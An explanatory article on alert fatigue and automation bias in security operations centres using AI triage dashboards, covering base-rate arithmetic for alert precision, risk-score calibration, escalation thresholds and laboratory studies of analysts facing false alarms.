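# Alert fatigue and automation bias in security operations centres that use AI dashboards

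## How a security operations centre turns recorded events into a ranked list of alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Large companies, banks, hospitals and government departments run their own SOC or hire a specialist firm to provide one. Most of the team's daily work arrives as alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some recorded activity may be an attack. Most alerts are false because real attacks are rare among the events the tools watch. There are also more alerts than the staff can investigate. Software firms have responded with AI dashboards, which rank the alerts, explain them in prose and sometimes close them before anyone has looked.

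Researchers worry about two human weaknesses in this arrangement. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response after long exposure to many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

### One login, from log entry to decision

Suppose that at 03:12 somebody signs in to the email account of a clerk in the accounts department, from a country where the clerk has never signed in before. The login service writes a line in its log with the time, user name, network address, device and successful result. The line goes unread to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store that collects logs from firewalls, mail gateways, laptops and login services and compares them. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*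 (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) shows the same flow for security operations centres in general, with many data sources feeding the SIEM, which produces alerts that analysts investigate.

A detection rule, written in advance by an engineer at the SOC or the software vendor, turns the line into an alert. This one fires when a single network address fails to log in to thirty accounts within an hour and then succeeds on one. The pattern is typical of password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts so that none of them locks. The 03:12 login fits, so the rule raises an alert with a title, the clerk's name and a severity label. In the simplest set-up, the engineer fixed that label when writing the rule, so a break-in at the clerk's account gets the same severity as one at the finance director's.

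The alert then joins a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. A Tier 1 analyst does the first check, called triage, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts. Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for attacks that no rule caught.

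To check this alert properly, the Tier 1 analyst would open the clerk's sign-in history for the past month, the record of whether the clerk's phone approved the login, and the list of devices the clerk normally uses. The analyst would also check the mailbox settings, since an intruder will often add a rule that hides incoming replies from the owner. A phone call might settle the question faster. The alert could also have an innocent cause. Perhaps the company made everyone change passwords on Friday, dozens of phones behind a foreign branch office's gateway are still trying the old ones, and the clerk is visiting that branch. The alert looks the same in either case, and the records that would show the difference are spread across several screens, sometimes in several products, while the next alert waits.

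### What AI adds at each stage

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 works from 2015 to 2026, 87 of them core studies, and sorted the AI techniques by the stage at which they enter this workflow. Their four stages are filtering, prioritisation, correlation and what they call generative augmentation.

Before anyone sees an alert, a filtering model, commonly trained on analysts' earlier triage decisions, estimates whether it is harmless and suppresses it if so. Designers try to suppress as many alerts as they can while keeping the share of real attacks discarded within a set limit, typically below 2% in production systems according to Ndichu and colleagues. If analysts closed the last forty foreign-login alerts as business travel, the model will treat the next one as travel too, even if nobody checked the earlier ones. The survey warns that labels from fatigued analysts may carry their biases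 into the model.

Prioritisation puts the surviving alerts in order. The published scoring models combine the alert's severity with the importance of the machine, the user's privileges and recent behaviour, the reputation of the source address and matches with known attackers' methods. Microsoft describes a priority score from 0 to 100 in its June 2026 documentation for the Defender portal. Scores above 85 are red, those from 15 to 85 are orange and those below 15 are grey, so incidents scoring 16 and 84 share a colour. The score mixes the chance of an attack with the harm it would do, because its inputs include how critical the affected asset is and whether the threat is a high-profile one such as ransomware. A score of 20 therefore does not mean a 20% chance that the alert is real, although it is easy to misread it that way.

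Correlation joins alerts that seem to belong to one attack. If somebody adds a mailbox rule to the clerk's account at 03:20, that event looks like tidying on its own, but like theft in progress when seen with the failed logins and the successful login at 03:12. Microsoft's product first groups alerts into incidents and then ranks the incidents, so products need not follow the survey's order, which is a convenient way to sort studies.

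The newest layer is generative augmentation, in which a large language model gathers the records and writes a summary. In more ambitious products, it also gives a verdict on whether the alert is malicious or harmless. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a panel with the verdict, a confidence level and a short explanation at the top. A verdict can also trigger further steps without an analyst's involvement. In Google's *Agentic Automation*, the verdict and a confidence score become inputs to a playbook, a stored sequence of automatic actions.

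An earlier review of the same field, *Alert fatigue in security operations centres* by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), sorts studies by how much of the decision stays with a person. In automation the machine acts alone, in augmentation it informs a human decision, and in collaboration machine and analyst adapt to each other. Ndichu and colleagues applied that scheme to their 87 core studies and counted 55 of automation, 25 of augmentation and 7 of collaboration. Automation bias can only occur when a person has a decision to make, and most of the research leaves that person out. Only 9 of the 87 studies used real SOC alert data or a working deployment. Analysts may also dislike sharing decisions with a machine. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* by Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) reports that the 720 analysts surveyed favoured handling that was entirely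 human or entirely automated.

### What the products do, and what the analyst sees

Microsoft's incident queue groups and ranks alerts as a standard feature. Letting the AI close alerts it judges harmless, without a person looking at them, is less widespread. In March 2025 Microsoft introduced an agent for emails that employees report as suspicious, and it is now generally available. At the 2026 RSA Conference Microsoft extended the agent to alerts about identities and cloud systems. The company's May 2026 documentation still labels these newer uses "preview", including alerts about password spraying and suspicious mailbox rules. The clerk's login would also be a preview use. Google launched its triage agent as a public preview, and customers have to opt in.

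If Microsoft's agent judges an alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it labels it "False Positive" and resolves it, so a real attack that it wrongly dismisses gets no routine human check. False-alarm verdicts are by far the more common kind in email, since Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are harmless. The queue also hides resolved items by default, showing only new and in-progress ones.

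| What the AI has done | On the first screen | One click away | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked an incident (Microsoft) | Name, priority score, colour | Factors behind the score, recommended actions | Separate alerts and the log entries under them |
| Called an alert malicious (Microsoft) | Agent's tag in the queue | Verdict and key evidence | The agent's steps, then the original records |
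| Given a verdict (Google) | Verdict, confidence level and summary at the top of the panel | Investigation timeline | Original records |
| Closed an alert as harmless (Microsoft) | Nothing, under the default filter | The resolved item, once the analyst changes the filter | Verdict, reasoning and original records |

Dashboards are designed to make conclusions easier to reach than the evidence behind them. An analyst can therefore agree with a conclusion with almost no effort, but checking it takes work.

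Customers can also use a function in ways it was not designed for. A script that a user shared on KQL Search, a site for security queries and scripts, checks the Defender queue every five minutes and closes incidents with a priority score below 25. Microsoft's grey band for low priority stops at 15, so the script also closes some incidents that Microsoft marks as medium priority. The score is meant to help analysts decide what to read first, but the script uses it to decide which incidents go unread. One shared script does not show how common the practice is.

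### Fatigue, bias and their neighbours

The idea of alert fatigue came to security from hospitals, where staff surrounded by beeping monitors stopped reacting even to the alarms that mattered. *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, says the idea spread to SOCs in the 2010s and 2020s, as SIEM systems and detection tools multiplied.

Ndichu and colleagues try to make the idea measurable with three quantities. The uninvestigated rate is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The false positive rate, in their usage, is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. The third is the loss of accuracy over a shift,

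ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours at work. On their definition, fatigue sets in when at least one of these passes a limit that the centre has chosen for itself.

Only ΔQ looks like fatigue in the ordinary sense, and even it covers a single shift, while the hospital idea concerns habits that form over months. The uninvestigated rate can be high because of understaffing, since even a fresh and attentive analyst with a thousand alerts will leave most of them uninvestigated. An analyst who accepts every AI verdict with one click would have an uninvestigated rate of zero, so a centre could score well on that measure despite automation bias.

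Burnout is physical and emotional exhaustion from sustained stress at work. Frequent false alarms can contribute to it, but so can night shifts and bad managers. It is distinct from alert fatigue, since an analyst who isn't burned out may still have stopped reading the alerts from one particular noisy rule.

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline cockpits in 1998, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed with a laboratory study in 1999. It causes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it or rated it harmless, as when the clerk's login gets a grey score and nobody opens it. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation, as when the tool labels the login malicious and the analyst locks out a clerk who is in the branch office trying to pay suppliers.

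Security research took up automation bias late. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, screened 599 articles and kept 48. They knew of no earlier review that had discussed SOC automation in terms of bias, complacency and trust. Their review covers themes in existing papers, so it can be used to identify where bias might arise in a SOC but not to estimate how often it does.

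The complacency in their title is closely related to automation bias. It means watching an automated system too little because it usually works, and it can build up over weeks without any particular decision going wrong. Automation bias occurs when an analyst makes a decision and gives the system's verdict more weight than the evidence justifies. The two overlap heavily in omission errors, and an outside observer often cannot tell which one caused a miss.

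Justified reliance on a tool is harder to distinguish from automation bias. Suppose a tool errs on 10 of 1,000 alerts and an analyst working alone would err on 50. An analyst who always follows the tool makes 40 fewer errors, but in each of the 10 remaining cases they will appear, in hindsight, to have trusted the tool when they should have known better. Calling such an error bias requires showing that contrary evidence was available to the analyst and that the tool's record on that type of alert did not justify skipping the check.

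That record is not always available. Tilbury and Flowerday say tools should disclose their reliability over time and their confidence in each recommendation. Another of their papers, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), makes appraisal of the automation's performance one of four conditions for adopting it. Google compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts, but its *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* offers customers only measures of alert types, verdicts, time saved and usage. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* noted that the company's announcement gave no false-positive rates. An analyst with only this information may be right to rely on the tool but cannot confirm it.

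### Ignoring alarms and trusting machines

Alert fatigue leads analysts to dismiss alerts too readily, whereas automation bias is excessive trust in machine output, so the two fit together less easily than the literature tends to assume. The abstract of Tilbury and Flowerday's *Humans and Automation* (2024) combines them, stating that automation adds to the volume of alerts and that this raises the risk of automation bias and complacency to the point where analysts report "missing, ignoring, and not acting upon critical alerts". But an alert is itself a machine's output, so an analyst who ignores one is overruling a machine. This is the opposite of automation bias, unless the analyst ignored the alert because of some other machine output, such as a low score or a "harmless" verdict.

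Saving effort might explain both. Closing an alert takes much less work than investigating it, so a hurried analyst will welcome any output that justifies closing it. The habits that Ndichu and colleagues list for analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts fit this explanation well: blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. If this explanation is right, analysts should miss wrong "harmless" verdicts much more often than wrong "malicious" ones, and the gap should widen as the queue grows.

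Alternatively, analysts may be judging each tool by its record. They may distrust a rule that has been wrong ninety-nine times and trust an agent that has been right ninety-nine times, which is reasonable until a case breaks the pattern. If so, their trust should change with each tool's accuracy but not with workload alone. Alert fatigue and automation bias may also affect different analysts, or different centres, with nobody suffering from both. Only studies of the same person handling both a noisy rule and a mostly reliable verdict could rule that out.

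## What the arithmetic of rare attacks says about alerts and risk scores

When attacks are rare enough, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts, so a rule whose alerts are false 99 times in 100 isn't necessarily badly written. Axelsson worked out why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000, and Ndichu and colleagues still treat this constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue.

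### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson imagined a small site whose few dozen computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two break-ins happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate, here the share of records that belong to an attack, is therefore 20 in a million.

Tests of a detector usually measure how often it fires on attacks. An analyst needs the reverse: given that it has fired, how likely is an attack? Bayes' theorem leads from one to the other. Write I for "this record belongs to an attack" and A for "the detector raises an alert". Attacks that raise an alert make up a fraction P(I) × P(A|I) of all records, and harmless records that raise one make up P(not I) × P(A|not I). There are no other alerts, so the share of alerts that are real is

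P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)].

P(A|I) is the detector's recall, the share of real attacks it flags. P(A|not I) is its false positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert. The result, P(I|A), is its precision.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would classify a million events, 20 of them attacks, as follows.

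| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | 1,018 | 998,982 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18 of the 1,018 alerts, or 1.8%, are real. Better detection barely helps, since catching all 20 attacks would raise the figure to just under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 15%. Axelsson calculated that even a detector that catches every attack needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

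Accuracy, the share of all events that the detector classifies correctly, is useless here. The detector in the table is 99.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate.

People often confuse two quantities in the table. The false positive rate is 0.1%, while the false alarm share, the share of alerts that turn out to be false, is 98.2%. Both are called the "false alarm rate". Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers that use the term for either quantity, others that use it for the share of attacks missed, and a review that compared such figures as if they measured the same thing. So a vendor who advertises a false alarm rate of 0.1% and an analyst who complains of one of 98% may both be right about the same product.

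*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports figures from a working SOC that are more extreme than the example. According to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts per day, and 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. The false alarm share is 99.99% if failed attempts count as false alarms and about 73% if they don't, so any quoted share needs a definition.

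The number of false alerts also depends on whether a tool evaluates packets, records or events. Erbacher calculated that a tool which wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets, at a site that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift if each could check 12 alerts an hour. Nobody investigates packets one at a time, so this is better read as an argument against per-packet alerts than as a staffing estimate. Axelsson grouped every ten records into one event, which leaves 100,000 events a day with two attacks among them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduces false alerts from 1,000 a day to 100, but only about 2% of alerts are real with or without grouping.

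The same arithmetic applies to an AI triage tool, which works one step later, on alerts instead of events. Suppose 10 of 100,000 alerts are real, the proportion in Yang and colleagues' centre. A tool that escalates 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the harmless ones would pass on 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts would have about 99% fewer alerts to review, but more than 99% of the remaining alerts would be false.

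### Scores learned where attacks were common

Researchers and developers often use data with a far higher proportion of attacks than any SOC encounters, partly because a model learns little about a class with very few examples. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. This greatly raises reported precision. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) is about detecting floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. In one of its test sets, a third of the cases were attacks. The combined model missed 17 of 21,547 attacks and raised 259 false alerts on 42,623 harmless cases, so almost 99% of its alerts were real. If one case in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 14% at the same error rates.

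The shift distorts individual scores in the same way. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for converting a probability that is correct under one base rate into the probability that is correct under another. The conversion is easiest to follow in odds:

odds that the alert is real = odds before looking at it × strength of the evidence.

Suppose a model learned from data in which half the cases were attacks, and it gives the clerk's 03:12 login a score of 95%. The odds of an attack started at 1 to 1, and a probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 19. In a queue where one case in a thousand is an attack, the odds start at 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them to 19 to 999, a probability of 19/1,018, or about 1.9%. The login would need a score of 99.9% to have an even chance of being an attack in that queue.

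An analyst needs to know the mix of cases in the model's training data to make this correction. The correction also assumes that only the frequency of attacks changes, while attacks and harmless events still look as they did in the training data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) states the equivalent assumption for medical tests. It is reasonable in many clinics because diseases change slowly, but less so in security because attackers change their methods on purpose.

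Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They removed one family of web attacks at a time from everything a detector learned from, then tested it on that family. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve. ModernBERT, a language model they trained on the other families, gave between 37% and 60% of these attacks a probability below 5%, depending on the training run. A correction for rarity would lower those scores further.

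What a risk score means depends on the kind of harmless events a centre sees, as well as on the base rate of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the precision of one detector when 2% of cases were attacks. It was 11.7% when the rest were ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult harmless cases. The same detector would therefore be less useful in a centre whose administrators routinely run the same tools as intruders than in one whose staff mostly write letters.

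### What a ranking leaves out

Rankings avoid part of this problem. Correcting for a changed base rate lowers every score but doesn't change their order, so sorting alerts by the inflated scores gives the same list as sorting by the corrected ones. Researchers commonly grade rankings with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A shuffled list scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

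Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) show how useful a good ranking can be in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored alerts with simple statistics, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour, and tested the scores on eight sets of alerts. The combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for sorting by severity label. In the hardest set, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the combined score placed 43 of them in the top tenth of the list, compared with about 29 for sorting by severity.

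But that top tenth holds about 919 alerts, so under 5% of them are real. An analyst who starts at the top of the queue meets about twenty false alerts for every true one among those the tool marked as most urgent. Similarly, the detector of hijacked agents had a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

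A ranked list also doesn't show how much more likely one alert is to be a real attack than the next. The top three alerts might have probabilities of 90%, 4% and 3.9%, or of 4%, 3.9% and 3.8%, and the list would look identical. Most days have no attack, but some alert is still at the top, so an analyst who has learned that the top alert means danger will be misled on those days.

A risk score also doesn't show when data is missing. An alert may rank low because the evidence points to something harmless, or because a log that would have raised its score never arrived. Uetz and colleagues grouped alerts by machine or network address because most of the alerts in their data lacked a user name. A score based on such groups can't directly connect the traces of one stolen account used on five machines.

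The best version of the scoring method looks at alerts both before and after the one it scores, so with an hour-long window it has to wait half an hour. When it used only earlier alerts, its average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A new alert may therefore rank low because the rest of the attack hasn't happened yet.

Uetz and colleagues assume, realistically, that analysts work down the list until their time runs out, so the cut-off depends on staffing. If three analysts can read 300 alerts on a Monday and one can read 100 on a Sunday, analysts will read the 200th alert on Monday but not on Sunday, even though its risk is the same. The list does not show whether they stopped because the remaining alerts posed little danger or because their shift ended. Research practice encourages this confusion. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues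 (2025) reviewed papers at major machine-learning conferences and found that most judged a model at one fixed threshold or on its top few items. They recommend judging forecasts across a range of thresholds and base rates.

A score gives the absolute risk only if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency of attacks. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Uetz and colleagues use a variant that gives true and false alerts equal total weight, because otherwise a tool that always gave a score of 0 would look nearly perfect when attacks are rare. Their reason is sound, but equal weighting favours scores that would be right if half of all alerts were real. A good result on this measure therefore does not mean that 80% of alerts scored 0.8 are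 attacks.

Calibration alone is not enough either. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out in their medical paper that a forecaster who gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated but no help in making decisions. A SOC needs both a useful ranking of alerts and scores it can read as probabilities, and a tool may provide one without the other.

### Severity, probability and priority

An alert's severity is how much harm the attack would do if it were real. Its probability is how likely the attack is to be real. Its priority is how soon somebody should deal with it, which depends on severity, probability and the consequences of a delay.

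Suppose one alert has a 60% chance of being adware on a receptionist's computer, which would cost $500 to clean up. Another has a 2% chance of being an intruder on the server that controls every account in the company, with damage of $1 million. The expected loss is $300 for the adware and $20,000 for the intruder, so the analyst should open the server alert first, even though it is almost certainly false. A third alert has the same probability and severity as the server alert, but the suspected intruder would be copying files out right now. It has a higher priority because a half-hour delay could let the intruder take more files.

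A single coloured number cannot show all of this. Microsoft's priority score combines the chance of an attack with the importance of the machine, so a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster could get the same score. The nuisance needs a quick clean-up, while the possible disaster needs somebody to find out whether it is happening.

Severity labels are a poor substitute for probability. In three of Uetz and colleagues' eight data sets, sorting alerts by severity was no better than chance, or barely better. This is unsurprising, since rule writers set the labels by how bad an attack would be. The word "risk" is also confusing. Uetz and colleagues use "risk score" for a number meant to separate true alerts from false ones, and they deliberately left out adjustments for important machines because those are largely subjective. They suggest showing the component scores next to the total, which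 would at least let an analyst see why an alert ranks where it does.

### Why closed alerts make a tool look better than it is

An analyst who investigates an alert usually finds out whether it was real. When the tool closes an alert, nobody finds out unless the attack later comes to light in some other way. The centre can therefore measure precision, which needs only the escalated alerts, but not recall, which also needs the missed attacks.

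Say a tool receives 10,000 alerts and escalates 100, and analysts confirm 80 of those as attacks. Its precision is 80%. Its recall is also 80% if the 9,900 closed alerts contain 20 attacks, but 20% if they contain 320. The centre's reports would be the same in both cases.

Making the tool stricter will often improve the figures analysts can see while causing more attacks to be missed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew whether each alert was real. A language model triaged 114 alerts, of which 65 were real. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts for which the records it read included part of an attack. Before triage, 57% of the alerts in the queue were real; by the paper's counts, at least 85% of those that remained were. This would have looked like a great success to the analysts,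 even though 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection rules had caught no longer had any alert in the queue.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that were harmless. This is the right thing to ask about closures, but when attacks are rare, the value is high for almost any tool. Axelsson noticed the same effect in detectors. When a detector raises no alert, there is almost never an attack, however bad the detector is.

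Kisielewicz and colleagues projected results for a website that receives ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks of an unfamiliar kind. Under one of their decision rules, ModernBERT would close 6,509 of the attacks without further examination, yet more than 99.9% of the requests it closed would be harmless. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, would close only 248 attacks but raise 30,969 false alerts a day, compared with ModernBERT's 2,664. A manager who compared the two by false alerts would therefore choose ModernBERT, which would miss 26 times as many attacks.

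The missing feedback can also become permanent. When a rule produces too many false alerts, engineers often add an exception, for instance for a particular program or folder. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, which studies collections of detection rules, finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception prevents the alert from being created, so nobody can reopen it later as they could an alert closed in triage. Unless a centre checks what the tool discards, for instance by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, it cannot reliably estimate how many attacks it misses.

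### How likely must an attack be before someone should look?

If an alert has probability p of being real, closing it risks a missed attack, with expected cost p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative). Escalating it risks wasted work, with expected cost (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. The two are equal at

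p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this to SOCs and simulates alert displays built on it. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091, so an analyst should escalate an alert that is ten times as likely to be false as true. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the possible loss outweighs the annoyance.

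The formula requires a true probability. The clerk's login scored 95%, but its real probability of being an attack is 1.9%, well below the threshold of 0.091, so at a cost ratio of 10 to 1 the right decision is to close it. Investigating it would be justified only if a miss cost at least 53 times as much as a false alarm. Applying the threshold to the uncorrected score would send this alert and many like it to the analysts. The equivalent cut-off on the uncorrected scale is 99%.

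The simple version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but investigating a real attack takes time too. Elkan's general formula subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the mistake. If every investigation costs 1, a caught attack costs nothing more and a missed one costs 10, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. This is close to the simple version's threshold, and uncertainty about the cost ratio matters far more than the difference between them. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, on the grounds that a missed intruder keeps their access while a false alarm only wastes time. Nobody has shown that nine or ten is the right number for any particular centre.

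Dollar estimates give much larger ratios. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. Suppose that a five-minute check costs $5 and that every missed attack leads to a breach costing that much. A check would then be justified even if an alert had only a one-in-a-million chance of being a true attack. The average alert in Yang and colleagues' centre had a one-in-10,000 chance, so analysts there should check every alert. At 12 alerts an hour, checking all the alerts from the busiest day would take about 1,400 eight-hour shifts.

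The assumptions overstate the harm of missing an alert, since a later one may still expose the intruder. The larger flaw is that the formula treats each alert separately, as if there were unlimited analysts. When the queue is full, an analyst who spends five minutes on a false alarm can miss an attack they would have found in that time. This harm grows with the length of the queue, so the threshold should rise too. A centre that sets its threshold once, from a guess at the ratio between the harm of a false alarm and that of a missed attack, will have the wrong threshold whenever the volume of alerts changes.

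These calculations assume that the analyst checks each escalated alert equally well. Axelsson doubted this, because experience from power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false, and that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate. This was a conjecture, and Axelsson wrote that nobody had yet run experiments on it in computer security. The 1.8% from Bayes' theorem stays the same however many of the 1,018 alerts the analyst reads, and however carefully.

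## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and on following machine advice

Axelsson's doubts about how operators perform when half their alarms are false came from power stations, paper mills and ships. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the idea on security alerts. In one condition, 50% of the alerts were false. In the other, 86% were false, which is closer to what real tools produce.

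### When more of the alerts are false

The analysis included 51 participants, mostly students at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who played junior analysts. Each worked through 50 alerts about "impossible travel", which a tool raises when one account logs in from two cities too quickly for anyone to have made the trip. Such an alert may mean that someone stole a password, that the employee used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, or that a phone abroad connected through its home network. Participants had a written guide with typical travel times and chose whether to escalate each alert. Nobody told them how reliable the tool was or whether their answers were right. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false.

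| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (recall) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Alerts judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time on the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden found no significant difference between the groups in recall, which they call sensitivity, but the group with the higher false-alarm rate took 40% longer. That group's precision was also 47 percentage points lower, which the abstract gives as 47%. The relative drop was almost 60%.

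By Bayes' theorem, a smaller share of true alarms lowers precision even when judgement is equally good, and this can account for most of that fall. Given 25 true and 25 false alarms, an analyst who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would escalate 20 true and 5 false, a precision of 80%. Given 7 true and 43 false, the same analyst would be expected to escalate 5.6 true and 8.6 false, a precision of 39%. The two groups also judged about the same share of alerts correctly, which suggests that the high group's judgement was no worse.

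Layman and Roden suggest that the high group worked more slowly because people who rarely see a true alarm take longer to learn what one looks like. But the groups also contained different sorts of people. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Roden (2019) explains that all 20 students from one class went into the 50% group by mistake, although the published paper describes the assignment as random. Eleven participants were recruited by email or personal request instead of through a class. They averaged 23.6 minutes, and most of them were in the high group. If all eleven were, the rest of that group averaged about 16 minutes, compared with 14 in the 50% group, and more than half of the gap disappears.

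The thesis also gives the high group's false alarm share as 96%, not 86%. Both figures come from the same experiment, since the mean times match to the second decimal place (13.95 and 19.25 minutes). Roden counted 2 true and 48 false alarms in the high group. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), a paper about the collection of alerts, gives 7 and 43, although one of its tables has 6 and 44. The most likely explanation is that Roden and Layman later reclassified five false alarms as true. The collection holds 73 alerts in both accounts, but the thesis divides them into 25 true and 48 false, and the later papers into 30 and 43. The list of alerts by scenario in *Cry Wolf* still adds up to 25 and 48.

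Reclassifying five alerts reverses which group caught more true alarms on average. In the thesis, the high group caught 98% and the 50% group 84%. Roden suggested that analysts who see many false alarms learn what normal activity looks like, which makes an attack stand out. In the published paper, the high group caught 69% and the 50% group 78%, and the difference is not significant. The 98% was weak evidence anyway, because each person had only two true alarms to find and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious.

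Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment with a cleaner comparison. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real, then tested both on a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more real attacks in training caught more attacks in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Both groups faced the same proportion of real attacks in the test, so base rates cannot explain the difference. The weaker group's problem was lack of practice more than fatigue, and it could affect an analyst on the first day in a centre with many false alarms.

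### Rare attacks and crowded queues

People become more likely to miss something as it becomes rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested for this effect in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% condition, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

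According to Roden's thesis, Sawyer and Hancock divided thirty participants into three groups. If the groups were equal, ten people in the 1% condition each faced three attacks, giving about 30 chances to miss one. Three attack rates are too few to establish how performance varies with attack rate, so they are not enough to predict performance when one item in 10,000 is real.

When attacks are rare, a person can miss a larger share of them without being any worse at telling them from harmless email. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting one of them. That amount should rise as attacks become rarer, because the initial odds of an attack are lower. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a person should report an email only when the evidence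 multiplies those odds by more than 4 if 20% of emails are attacks, and by more than 99 if 1% are. At 1%, the person should therefore require evidence about 25 times as strong, and will miss a larger share of attacks as a result. This is a sensible way to reduce the total number of errors, but a poor one if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which a filter that blocks most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, so the person checking what gets through is more likely to miss them. Whether this applies to AI triage depends on which alerts the analyst is reading. A tool that closes mostly false alerts raises the share of real ones in the analyst's queue, which should make them easier to catch. But an analyst who samples closed alerts to check the tool's work is looking for very rare attacks among alerts already labelled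 harmless, and is likely to miss some of the tool's errors.

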